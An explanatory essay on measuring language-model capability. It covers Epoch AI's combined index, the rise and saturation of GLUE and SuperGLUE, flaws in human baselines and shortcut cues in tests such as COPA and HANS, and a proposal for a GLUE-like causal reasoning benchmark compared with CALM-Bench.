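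Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and had a computer adjust them to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the predictions don't determine the zero point. They set it by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

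Epoch AI rescales the numbers for its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. The values mean nothing by themselves, but the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch refits the whole index when new results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

In November 2026 Epoch also replaced the original fitting method with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible scores for each model and the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. They give a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is better than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is better than Claude Fable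 5.1. GLUE ranked models by a single average, which didn't show whether a lead might be due to chance.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set the record of 174. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and GPT-4 had about 126 in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

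### What one number gains and hides

Researchers can follow progress for much longer with an index that merges many tests than with a single test. An easy benchmark can't separate two models that both get almost everything right, and a hard one can't separate two that both fail, but an index that includes both benchmarks can separate each pair. Ho and colleagues also compared the index with models' time horizons, which measure how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Half of the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison accounted for 62% or less.

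Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and say they assumed it could for simplicity. Their prediction errors show where this assumption fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, an image-based test. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

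These differences can change which model looks best. Soon after GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led overall, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, however, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra scored 164, so the overall ranking was a poor guide for someone choosing a model to write code.

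GLUE's overall score hid a similar reversal at its launch. The model with the best score, 70.0, was trained on all the tasks together, while a version trained separately for each task scored 66.5. On the diagnostic set, the separately trained version did better, with 28 against 22 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues suspected that learning the other tasks interfered with learning entailment.

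Both scores were poor, but a reader could not tell how poor from the GLUE score of 70.0. Better statistics have not solved this problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

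## How models passed GLUE and SuperGLUE, and what that showed

Newer models soon beat the launch model's GLUE score of 70.0. *SuperGLUE* reports 72.8 for GPT, an early OpenAI model, and 80.2 for Google's BERT. When Nangia and Bowman wrote up their comparison of models with people in May 2019, the best model had 83.9. By early July a newer model, XLNet, had 88.4, 1.3 points above the human baseline of 87.1.

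| Date | Model | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, at launch | Wang and colleagues' joint model with ELMo | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| 2018 | BERT | 80.2 |
| 24 May 2019 | BigBird (BERT trained on several tasks together) | 83.9 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| January 2021 | DeBERTa, from Microsoft | 90.8 |

### What drove the rise

GPT, BERT and XLNet all learn in two steps. The first, pretraining, uses huge amounts of ordinary text without labels. BERT's developers hid some words in a text and trained the network to fill them in. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "a new store opened beside the new mall", with "store" and "mall" hidden. To fill such gaps well, a network has to learn grammar and some facts about the world. Nobody has to write any answers, because the text already contains them. In the second step, fine-tuning, developers train the network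 a little more on each task's labelled examples.

Scores also depended on how much of a sentence the network used to interpret each word. Of the launch models that pretrained only on single words and learned each task separately, the best scored 63.7. Such a model has the same list of numbers for "bank" whether the word means a lender or the side of a river. ELMo, which uses the neighbouring words, raised the score to 66.5. GPT interprets each word using the words before it. BERT uses the words on both sides, so in "The bank raised its rates" it can use "rates" to determine what "bank" means.

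*SuperGLUE* also credits larger models, more computing power and more text. But He and colleagues showed that a better design could score higher with less text. They compared models with the same number of layers on the development sets of the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI. BERT averaged 84.05, RoBERTa 88.82, XLNet 89.15 and their own DeBERTa 90.00. DeBERTa was pretrained on about half as much text as RoBERTa and XLNet. Its main novelty is using separate lists of numbers for a word's identity and its position.

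More than a third of the gain from BERT to DeBERTa in that comparison came from RTE, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 88.3%. Teams found they could make up for RTE's small training set by training a model first on MNLI and then on RTE. Models did little better than chance on RTE when GLUE launched, but by July 2019 the best reached 86.3%.

Between May and July, teams found a way to generate more training data for pronoun puzzles, which raised scores on WNLI. That rise can account for 2.8 of the 4.5 points in the last jump in the best GLUE score.

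### What GLUE achieved

GLUE let researchers compare very different models on the same nine tasks, and its website scored the results. Developers of pretrained models needed such a comparison because their main claim was that one pretrained network could do well on many tasks. Raji and colleagues, who criticise GLUE on other grounds, agree that BERT's success first became clear through GLUE.

Other groups built similar benchmarks for other languages. AL Jallad and colleagues list examples in French, Japanese, Korean, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Arabic and Chinese. The Chinese one is also called CLUE but is unrelated to the causal proposal. Most of these benchmarks have no diagnostic set, so they give users scores but little help in finding a model's weaknesses.

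### The human baseline of 87.1

Nangia and Bowman hired workers online. For each task, workers read short instructions and tried 20 practice examples, and they could click a button to see the right answers. Workers who scored below 65% could not continue, but this filtered out few people because they could change their answers after seeing the right ones.

The main test used 500 questions chosen at random from each task's test set, or 145 for WNLI. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted, except on STS-B, where workers rated similarity and their five ratings were averaged. GLUE's organisers scored the answers privately because the website accepts only answers to a complete test set.

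Nangia and Bowman call their estimate of human performance conservative, and there is good evidence that better-trained people would do better. On CoLA, the workers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. On QQP, Nangia and Bowman couldn't write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels, and BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points on F1.

To see how much unclear questions hurt the workers, they also looked only at questions on which all five workers agreed:

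| | All sampled questions | All five workers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.1 | 93.7 |
| BERT | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| Gap | 6.6 | 10.2 |

Questions that everyone agrees on tend to be easy, so the 93.7 is not an estimate of how well careful people would do on the whole test. But if these questions were only easier, BERT should have gained about as much as people did. It gained less than half as much, which suggests that vague instructions lowered the workers' scores but not those of BERT, which had learned each dataset's labelling conventions from its training examples.

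The comparison between models and people also depends on how many examples each has seen. BERT's average fell to 75.8 with at most 5,000 training examples per task, 70.7 with 1,000, and 68.5 with 500. On MRPC and QQP, where it had beaten people, it fell behind them at 1,000 examples. On QNLI it lost only 7 points even with 500 examples, perhaps because both QNLI and BERT's pretraining text come from Wikipedia. When XLNet beat people in July 2019, it had seen up to 393,000 examples of a task, while the people had seen 20.

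Someone who only wants to know which answers are better may not care about this. In a causal battery of prompts, however, a model and a person could get the same instructions and the same few examples, because prompting uses no training set.

### SuperGLUE

Nangia, Bowman and others from the GLUE team launched a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. They asked other researchers to suggest tasks and received about 30 proposals. They rejected some because of licensing problems or complicated formats, then tested BERT and people on the rest and dropped any task that was too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. Bowman and Dahl (2021) recall in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that most of the proposals failed because BERT already matched the majority vote of human workers.

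Eight tasks remained. Two of them, RTE and WSC, came from GLUE, where WSC's pronoun puzzles were the basis for WNLI. The table's third column gives the scores of the team's best baseline, a BERT model first trained on related tasks. The last column gives DeBERTa's scores in January 2021, as *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) lists them. For tasks with two metrics, the table gives the average.

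| Task | What the model must do | Best baseline, 2019 | People | DeBERTa, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 79.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Judge whether a writer is committed to a claim | 87.6 | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 73.8 | 100 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark each suggested answer about a paragraph true or false | 47.1 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
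| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a news story | 71.7 | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text follows from another | 79.0 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense in two texts | 69.5 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 64.3 | 100 | 95.9 |
| Mean | | 71.5 | 89.8 | 90.3 |

SuperGLUE also closed some of GLUE's loopholes. It forbids systems from sharing information between test questions, which rules out the pairing that had raised QNLI scores. Teams may submit at most twice a day and six times a month. The pronoun task's training and development sets no longer share sentences. Three tasks have fewer than 600 training examples, so that models can't rely on large training sets.

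The team expected the gaps of 10 to 35 points between its baseline and human scores to "be challenging to close", but models closed the overall gap in about 20 months. A single DeBERTa model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) scored 89.9, just above the human score of 89.8. According to Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, Google's T5 + Meena reached 90.2 on 5 January 2021, and several DeBERTa models combined reached 90.3 the next day.

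DeBERTa's half-point lead over people on SuperGLUE is small and comes from one task, MultiRC. Its 9-point lead there added 1.1 points to its average. People still led on five of the eight tasks, and without MultiRC their average would be ahead, 93.1 to 92.3. In 2019, a single task, WNLI, had likewise put people ahead on GLUE.

*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* uses the geometric mean to put people ahead of DeBERTa, 88.7 to 87.6, but includes two diagnostic sets that don't count toward the SuperGLUE score. On the eight scored tasks alone, the geometric mean also puts DeBERTa first, 89.9 to 89.1. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* is more careful than either ranking, saying that models had passed the human average but not human performance on every task.

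### COPA, a causal task that models nearly solved

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, matters most for the causal proposal because it is a causal reasoning test that has already been through this process. Melissa Roemmele and others published it in 2011. Each question gives a statement, asks for its cause or its result, and offers two options. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024) gives the example "I tipped the bottle. What happened as a result?", where the options are that the liquid in the bottle froze and that it poured out.

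The wrong option should be related to the statement in meaning or time but have no clear causal link to it. This rule was meant to stop programs from succeeding just by counting which words often occur together. Guessing scores 50%, and people score 100%.

| Date of result | System | COPA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Entries in a research contest | 60–65% |
| 2019 | SuperGLUE's best baseline | 73.8% |
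| 2019 | Best result when SuperGLUE appeared | 84.4% |
| 2021 | DeBERTa (several models combined) | 98.4% |
| 2024 | Llama 2 70B, prompted with four examples | 97.6% |
| 2025 | Claude 3 Opus, prompted to reason step by step | 99.1% |

The last figure comes from *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). Roemmele and Gordon concluded that their benchmark would soon be out of date. They also noted that the test questions are available online, so models may have seen them in training.

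Scores from prompted models also depend heavily on the prompt. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 95.1% on COPA when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) cites a score of 58.0% for ChatGPT, which then ran on a related model, when the prompt included no examples. The two versions may have differed in other ways too, but such a large gap makes it hard to say what a single COPA score for GPT-3.5 would mean.

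COPA also contained shortcuts. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports that a model shown only the two options, and not the statement, got 59.6% right, when it should have done no better than the 50% expected from guessing. One reason is that some common words appear more often in right options than in wrong ones. When "a" occurs in only one of the two options, that option is right 57.5% of the time.

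The researchers then split the test questions into 190 that a model could get right without the statement and 310 that it could not. BERT got 83.9% of the first group right, but only 71.9% of the second. So they wrote a second statement for every training question that made the wrong option right. For example, one question's options are that a woman was in a good mood or that she was nervous. The first is the cause of the original statement, "The woman hummed to herself", and the second is the cause of the new one, "The woman trembled". Every option is now right once and wrong once, so a model can't find the answer from the options alone.

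| Model | Training data | Questions with shortcuts | Questions without |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Balanced | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | Original | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 88.9% | 89.0% |

With balanced training data, BERT lost its advantage on the questions with shortcuts but did slightly better on the rest, so it had learned something about the task itself. RoBERTa's overall score improved. Shortcuts can explain part of BERT's score, but not why later models did so well.

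Even without shortcuts, COPA tests only a small part of causal reasoning. A model can answer the question about the tipped bottle by recalling what happens to the liquid. No question includes data or a causal graph, or requires the model to distinguish observation from intervention. A model could answer every COPA question correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the hospital's records on the invented drug.

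Roemmele and Gordon also tested a related skill by asking eleven models to write COPA questions. Human judges accepted only 46% of the questions written by Llama 2 70B, which had answered 97.6% of the original questions correctly. One rejected question, from a smaller model, was about what happened when "we opened the envelope", and its options were finding $1,000 and finding nothing, which are equally good answers. Writing a good question is harder than answering one, so the low figure doesn't show that the model's answers came from luck. Models that answered more questions correctly also tended to have more of their own questions accepted, with a rank correlation of 0.87. COPA scores therefore helped predict a skill that COPA doesn't test, at least until nearly every model got nearly every question right.

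### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In July 2019, XLNet's average score on GLUE passed the human average, but the best models were still far behind people on GLUE's diagnostic set. They scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance. On some features of language, the models performed at or below chance. They had trouble with "or", and with words like "no", which reverse the usual direction of an inference. "I have a brown dog" implies "I have a dog", but "I have no dog" implies "I have no brown dog".

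This evidence suggests that GLUE scores had risen faster than the ability they were meant to measure. Models later improved on the diagnostic set, which SuperGLUE kept with two labels instead of three. SuperGLUE's best baseline scored 38 on it in 2019, against 77 for people. By 2023, according to Declerck and colleagues, Google's PaLM had scored 72.9.

A team could still top the leaderboard without doing well on the diagnostic set, because that set doesn't affect the ranking. Vega v2, the leading system in Declerck and colleagues' table, scored −0.4 on it, which is no better than guessing. A model this strong on the other tasks was unlikely to do so badly, so the team may not have bothered to submit proper answers.

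McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS for models trained on entailment tasks such as MNLI. In MNLI, a second sentence that shares most of its words with the first usually follows from it. HANS contains pairs where this rule gives the wrong answer, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". Declerck and colleagues report that BERT came close to human accuracy on the usual test data but fell to chance level or below on tests like this. BERT had learned a rule that was right for most of the usual test data.

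Question answering had a similar problem. Declerck and colleagues cite a study in which the model BART answered the questions in one dataset from memory. Its accuracy was 76% on questions it had seen in training, but less than 2% when neither the question nor its answer had appeared in the training data.

Failures on HANS matter because GLUE was meant to measure language understanding, and anyone who understands English knows that the judge and the lawyer have changed places. A rule that fails on HANS may still be useful, though, because HANS is deliberately unusual, and sentences that share all their words but not their meaning are rare in ordinary text.

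### Unfair comparisons with people

Declerck and colleagues argue that claims of "superhuman" language understanding had no sound basis. Their main complaints about SuperGLUE are:

- Models answered the whole test set, but people answered only a sample of it. For BoolQ the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test set.
- On most tasks, five people voted on each answer. On WiC, the human score was the average of people working alone, and a group vote usually does better.
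- The workers on ReCoRD earned about $3.60 an hour, and nobody reported what those on MultiRC earned. Poorly paid people may not try very hard.
- Some of the official answers are wrong. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with it, and the official answer is yes.

Not all of these favour the models. A random sample is as likely to make people look too good as too bad, so it only makes the human score less certain, but with 100 questions the uncertainty is large. Workers who would get 89% of all BoolQ questions right could easily score from 83% to 95% on a sample of 100. This would move the human average by up to 0.8 points either way, which is more than DeBERTa's lead.

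Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because they do favour the models. Bowman and Dahl illustrate this by asking whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some would disagree. A person gives their own opinion, while a model can learn from the training set which opinion the labellers usually held. It can then score higher than each person without understanding the sentences any better.

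Declerck and colleagues accept that their argument doesn't show that people were better than the models either. Nobody had compared the two fairly. DeBERTa's result in January 2021 therefore showed that SuperGLUE no longer separated the best models from people, but not which of them understood English better.

### How general the ability was

Raji and colleagues object to the claim that GLUE is a general test of language understanding. Language depends on knowledge of the world and on guessing what a speaker has in mind, and a test made only of short texts can't measure all of this. GLUE's scored tasks are all in English, and they do not cover pragmatics, which is how people convey more than the literal meaning of their words. They also say that GLUE mixes up two abilities, handling a language and knowing facts. A speaker can use the same grammar on any topic, but a test might require any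 number of facts.

The way people used the scores is partly to blame. In a post, Microsoft called DeBERTa's result "an important milestone toward general AI", which Raji and colleagues cite as an example of overclaiming. In the same post, Microsoft said the model was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding, because people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration.

The criticism is weaker when applied to combined scores in general. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show whether a model does well across the benchmark's tasks, which is what developers of pretrained models needed to know. Epoch AI's index, which also combines many tests, correlates with the length of the tasks a model can complete, although the index doesn't include that measure. So a combined score can predict something outside its own tests, but researchers have to check what it predicts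 and can't assume from the benchmark's name that it covers a whole ability.

### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

Bowman helped build both benchmarks. In 2021 he and Dahl wrote that benchmarking in language understanding "is broken", and set four conditions for a good benchmark.

First, a better score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task. BERT's results on HANS show that GLUE did not meet this condition. Bowman and Dahl say they know of no simple test for it, so a benchmark's designers can't prove they have met it.

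The labels should also be correct and clear. Bowman and Dahl cite a study in which 20% of the examples in several entailment datasets were significantly ambiguous. Designers can remove these examples, but then the benchmark no longer tests how models handle ambiguity. They can instead ask models to predict how people's answers divide, which requires many more human answers per question.

The test should also be large enough to detect real differences. A few thousand hard questions are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the errors, 5%, but detecting it takes a far larger test. Ten human labels for each of 500,000 examples would cost over $1 million. Harder questions are a cheaper solution, as long as their difficulty comes from the abilities the test is meant to measure.

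Finally, a benchmark should not reward models for harmful social biases. Teams that submit to SuperGLUE are supposed to report results on a set of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun, but most papers omit these results. Bowman and Dahl accept that people will not all agree on a complete list of biases, and suggest adding separate tests for particular biases.

They disagree with researchers who respond to saturation by collecting questions that current models get wrong. Such a test always looks hard, but it can reward a model for being different instead of better. Suppose models A and B each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and only 2 of those questions are the same for both. On a test made of the 10 questions A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although the two models are equally good.

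Declerck and colleagues see more value in this approach because the test can change as models improve, whereas a fixed test soon becomes too easy. But they warn that it can give too much weight to rare cases. Bowman and Dahl would allow it as an occasional contest between several models, alongside an ordinary test. For a causal battery, this would mean drawing the main set of questions from an account of causal reasoning, not from the questions current models get wrong.

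Raji and colleagues go further and doubt that anyone can repair general benchmarks. They recommend testing models on specific, well-defined tasks and studying their errors more closely. The two positions differ less for causal reasoning, where theory defines the questions much more precisely than it does for "language understanding".

### What became of GLUE

In VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, Bowman said in January 2021 that there was no reason to believe SuperGLUE could detect much further progress. He did not expect a successor soon. The best SuperGLUE scores rose only to about 91.3 in 2022. *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site CodeSOTA, describes SuperGLUE as effectively retired since late 2022 and says that developers of the leading models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, do not submit them to the leaderboard.

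Researchers have kept using both benchmarks for smaller questions. *EmbBERT* and *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, both from 2025, use GLUE to test a compact model and a training method, respectively. GLUE's familiar tasks and many earlier results help researchers see whether a change helps or hurts, which doesn't require the hardest test available.

SuperGLUE was also harder for prompted models than for fine-tuned ones. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tests DeBERTa by prompting it without training it on the tasks. With one worked example in each prompt, DeBERTa averages 68.4, close to the 68.9 of the much larger GPT-3. The fine-tuned version of DeBERTa scores more than 20 points higher. A benchmark can therefore be saturated for fine-tuned models while prompted models still have room to improve.

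Models also overtook people on other benchmarks of the period. Declerck and colleagues found that by 2023 the human baseline had fallen to 30th place on SQuAD 2.0 and 21st on RACE, two reading tests, and to 7th on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The best system on RACE scored almost 20 points higher than people. People still scored higher on a set of mathematical questions, 87% against 54.2%, but mathematics has since become a strength of leading models. Roemmele and Gordon describe this as the normal life cycle of a benchmark, in which a harder test replaces one that models have mastered.

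Epoch AI's index can outlast any single benchmark because Epoch keeps adding new ones. GLUE's nine tasks were fixed, so once models had mastered them, the score could barely rise further.

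## The proposal for a causal counterpart to GLUE

In 2024, Yang and colleagues, four Oxford statisticians, proposed a battery of causal tests patterned on GLUE. Developers of the leading models had stopped reporting GLUE scores by then, but the statisticians wanted to copy its role as a common standard. Dozens of causal tests for language models already existed, but researchers had not agreed on which ones a model should pass.

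Yang and colleagues gathered 39 datasets and tasks, starting from earlier surveys and BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They judged the tests by reading the questions and citing other people's experiments, and ran no models themselves.

### Two ways of sorting causal questions

Yang and colleagues sorted the tests with Pearl's ladder and with a scheme from Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, which has three types of question:

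| Type | Example | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Known causal facts | Will my minor spine injury make my shoulder numb? | Medical knowledge that people have already written down |
| New knowledge from data | Here are measurements of two climate variables. Does A cause B, or B cause A? | Patterns in the data, plus assumptions |
| Quantitative effects of actions | I have 1,000 dealers and can give membership to 100. Which 100 will add the most revenue? | An estimate of the effect on each dealer |

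Zhang and colleagues put such questions to GPT-4, through Microsoft's Bing, in March 2023. It answered the spine question well, even when they replaced "shoulder" with a roundabout description of the same muscles. It failed on the other two types unless they prompted it further. It could then write and run a statistical program, but it often chose an unsuitable method. Zhang and colleagues expected language models to solve the questions about known facts soon. For the rest, they suggested connecting models to causal software, much as a model can call a calculator instead of learning to multiply. Models now often use software this way, so the paper's assessment of the two harder types applies to early 2023.

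The two schemes match only loosely, although Yang and colleagues write that they align. All three examples in the table are questions about doing, because each is about what would change if something else changed. The ladder sorts questions by their content, while Zhang and colleagues' types sort them by where the answer comes from. A battery with one task for each rung could therefore contain only questions about known facts. CRASS, one of the 39 datasets, was written to test counterfactual reasoning, the top rung, but Yang and colleagues class it as a test of lower-level reasoning.

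Zhang later helped to build *CARL-GT* (Tu, Kjellström and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with similar categories. It tested five small open models on reading a causal graph, discovering causal relations from a table of 50 rows, and predicting the results of interventions and counterfactuals. Models' scores were more closely related between tasks on the same topic in different categories than between tasks in the same category. Five models are too few to settle how causal skills cluster, but the result suggests that a sensible-looking category may not correspond to a single skill.

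### Answers from memory

The review's main finding is that models could answer many of the 39 tests by retrieval, recalling facts or texts from their training instead of reasoning from the information in the question. One test asks what happens to a block when someone removes its only support. Another kind of question asks what will happen if you forget your umbrella and it rains in the afternoon. Yang and colleagues point out that the training data contain millions of stories about weather and umbrellas, so a model can answer without reasoning.

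The proposal places 21 of the 39 datasets in the two groups it describes as weakest. One group requires models to pick out causes and effects, and the other relies on common sense.

Yang and colleagues accept that people also use memory for such questions, and that knowledge is a necessary part of causal reasoning. But they argue that a person could answer just as well if the setting were fictional, and that these tests don't show whether a model could. This is a good reason to distrust a high score, but it doesn't prove that the models relied on memory. Proving that requires changing the familiar details and seeing whether the answers get worse. Yang and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which models did worse on questions about feeding an animal when the word "cats" became "pets". Two years later, *CausalFlip* (2026) similarly argued that models can often score well on older reasoning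 tests, including COPA, by using associations between words.

### Faults in the questions and the scoring

Some of the other problems come from the format. In one test, a model reads that a woman was suspended from her job at a food plant, came back with a gun, killed two women and injured a third co-worker. It must determine whether "suspended" and "injuring" are causally related. The right answer is yes, but a model that always assumes a causal link would also answer yes. Yang and colleagues report that models tend to assume such a link when they have to choose. When the answer options are longer, a model can pick the one whose words are most similar to the question.

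Stories have a related weakness, because they usually tell events in order. If B comes after A, a model may guess that A caused B, and in most stories it will be right.

Questions about causal graphs can be ambiguous if they cover only two variables at a time. For example, if rain makes roads wet and wet roads cause crashes, then rain indirectly causes crashes. But the graph has no arrow from rain to crashes, so a test that checks for arrows would mark "yes" as the wrong answer to "Does rain cause crashes?" Yang and colleagues suggest asking about all the variables together.

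Tests that ask for an explanation avoid multiple choice, but they need a way to score free text. One of them asks why a blow to the head left a man unconscious, and its model answer is "Hit to head caused brain disruption, leading to unconsciousness." A common metric, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts. Here is how it would treat two other answers:

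- "The blow gave him a concussion, so he passed out" is a good explanation, but it shares no words with the model answer and scores 0.
- "Unconsciousness caused brain disruption, leading to hit to head" has cause and effect the wrong way round, but it matches five of the nine words in order and scores 56%.

Yang and colleagues call the scoring of causal explanations on a large scale an open research question.

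They also found bad items in e-CARE, a dataset of causal questions with explanations. One item says that Mary sent her boyfriend a crying emoticon and he called at once to comfort her. The official explanation, that emoticons are combinations of characters that represent emotions, is true but doesn't explain why he called. Another item asks for the cause of "She sells rose seeds for a living". Even a careful person might hesitate between the two options, which are that Maria plants a lot of roses, and that the woman's husband expected her to get rich because she said she had a great harvest.

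Finally, some of the tests aren't about causes. In one, the question is "Ed remained to be convinced. Was Ed convinced?" The answer depends on the meaning of "remained to be". Yang and colleagues would exclude this test, along with reading tests such as RACE that other researchers had listed as causal.

### One sentence and four criteria

Yang and colleagues propose CLUE, a "minimal but exhaustive set of tasks", in a single sentence of their conclusion, where they call their review a step towards a framework that follows GLUE's example. They don't list the tasks, say how to score them or set a pass mark.

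The proposal gives four criteria for a good causal benchmark or set of benchmarks. The table applies them to a COPA question and to a question about the invented drug from the hospital example, assuming the prompt includes the hospital's records and the causal graph.

| Criterion | Meaning | COPA: "I tipped the bottle. What happened as a result?" | "If every patient got the drug, what share would survive?" |
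|---|---|---|---|
| Causal rather than correlative | Uses causal language and deals with interventions or counterfactuals | Partly: it asks for an effect, but common associations may be enough | Yes |
| Open-ended | Offers no fixed list of answers | No: two options | Yes: any percentage |
| Scalable | Can add factors step by step while keeping the same causal structure | No: one step | Yes: add more variables to the graph |
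| Non-retrievable | Uses fictional or uninformative settings, so that nobody can look up the answer | No | Yes: the drug doesn't exist |

A single question can meet all four criteria. Yang and colleagues say that all four are at least desirable, but not all are necessary. They don't say which matter most, except that retrieval is "perhaps" the most important concern.

The criteria also don't establish whether a set of questions is minimal or exhaustive, the two properties that make CLUE ambitious. A hundred questions about the same invented drug could meet all four criteria, but the set would be neither. The criteria help to judge a question or a dataset, but a battery also needs rules for choosing which questions belong together.

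Applying the demand for interventions or counterfactuals to every task would make a battery worse, because it would remove questions about what was observed. A model that always adjusts for blood pressure would correctly answer 25% to the question about treating everybody, but it would give the wrong answer for the share of treated patients in the records who survived, which is 74%. Only a battery with both questions can show whether the model distinguishes them. The criterion makes more sense when applied to the battery as a whole.

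Scalability is hard to interpret because a model whose accuracy falls as the graph grows may lack the causal method or may just be making slips. Yang and colleagues argue that one more variable should make no difference to a machine that has really learned the method, at least within the limits of its capacity. But people who know how to multiply also make more mistakes with longer numbers.

### How far the analogy with GLUE holds

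| | GLUE | CLUE as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Existing datasets, mostly public | New or fictional questions |
| Form of answer | One label or number | Open-ended |
| Scoring | Automatic, by a website | Undecided; free-text explanations are hard to score |
| Choice of tasks | A varied selection from what the field already used | A minimal set that covers causal reasoning |
| Source of difficulty | Small training sets and unfamiliar kinds of text | More factors in the question |
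| Meaning of a high score | Better than other models on these nine tasks | Successful at causal reasoning |
| What exists | Datasets, baseline models, a website and a diagnostic set | Four criteria and a list of existing tests |

By reusing datasets, GLUE's organisers avoided writing hundreds of thousands of questions and started with tasks that other researchers already respected. CLUE would have neither advantage. Yang and colleagues say that nobody should test a language model on an existing dataset without a guarantee that the model was not trained on it, and for most public datasets nobody outside the developer can give that guarantee.

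A designer could try to reuse old questions by rewriting them. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names of real people and things with made-up words, so that a model could no longer look up "George Washington", for example. This wouldn't fully satisfy Yang and colleagues, who also object to questions whose causal structure a model has seen before. Changing the names in a story may leave that structure the same.

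The conflict over scoring is easier to resolve. GLUE's website could mark hundreds of thousands of answers because each was a label or a number, and a question without options can still have a numeric answer. The correct answer to the drug question is 25%, and a wrong answer can show what went wrong. For example, a model that answers 74% has given the survival rate among patients who took the drug. Tu and colleagues already score interventions and counterfactuals by the distance between the model's number and the correct one. But numeric answers leave out a good deal, such as whether a model can explain why a treatment works or notice that a question has no answer.

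The most fundamental difference is that GLUE's tasks are a sample of what researchers were working on, whereas CLUE's would be presented as covering what causal reasoning consists of. GLUE could have left out the film reviews without being wrong. But if CLUE left out one important kind of causal question, its claim to coverage would be false, because a model could complete every task and still lack part of the ability. Raji and colleagues' objection that GLUE's tasks were chosen for convenience and not from a theory would therefore count much more heavily against CLUE.

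### CALM-Bench, the most literal copy

Another group had already built something much closer to a causal GLUE. *CALM-Bench* (Dalal, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2023) combines six existing question-answering datasets. Its direct inspiration was RAINBOW, a similar suite for common sense, but like GLUE, it uses public datasets, one network with a separate component for each task, and an average that weights every task equally.

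| Task | What the model must do | Training examples | Score of the best model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | Choose which of two events best explains two observations about a social situation | 169,654 | 0.65 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 800 | 0.80 |
| CosmosQA | Choose the likeliest cause or effect in an everyday story, from four options | 25,262 | 0.65 |
| e-CARE | Choose the likelier cause or effect, sometimes with scientific knowledge | 14,929 | 0.78 |
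| ROPES | Apply a passage about causes to a new situation | 10,924 | 0.58 |
| WIQA | Say whether a change in one step of a natural process leads to more, less or no change in something else | 29,808 | 0.77 |
| Mean | | | 0.71 |

The best model used ERNIE 2.0, which has the same size and design as the smaller BERT but training meant to teach it more facts. It averaged 0.71 when trained on four of the tasks together and then briefly on each one, compared with 0.65 when trained on each task separately. Random guessing would average about 0.35, even with no credit for ROPES, the only task that isn't multiple choice. So, as with GLUE's launch model, the average was only a little more than halfway from guessing to a perfect score.

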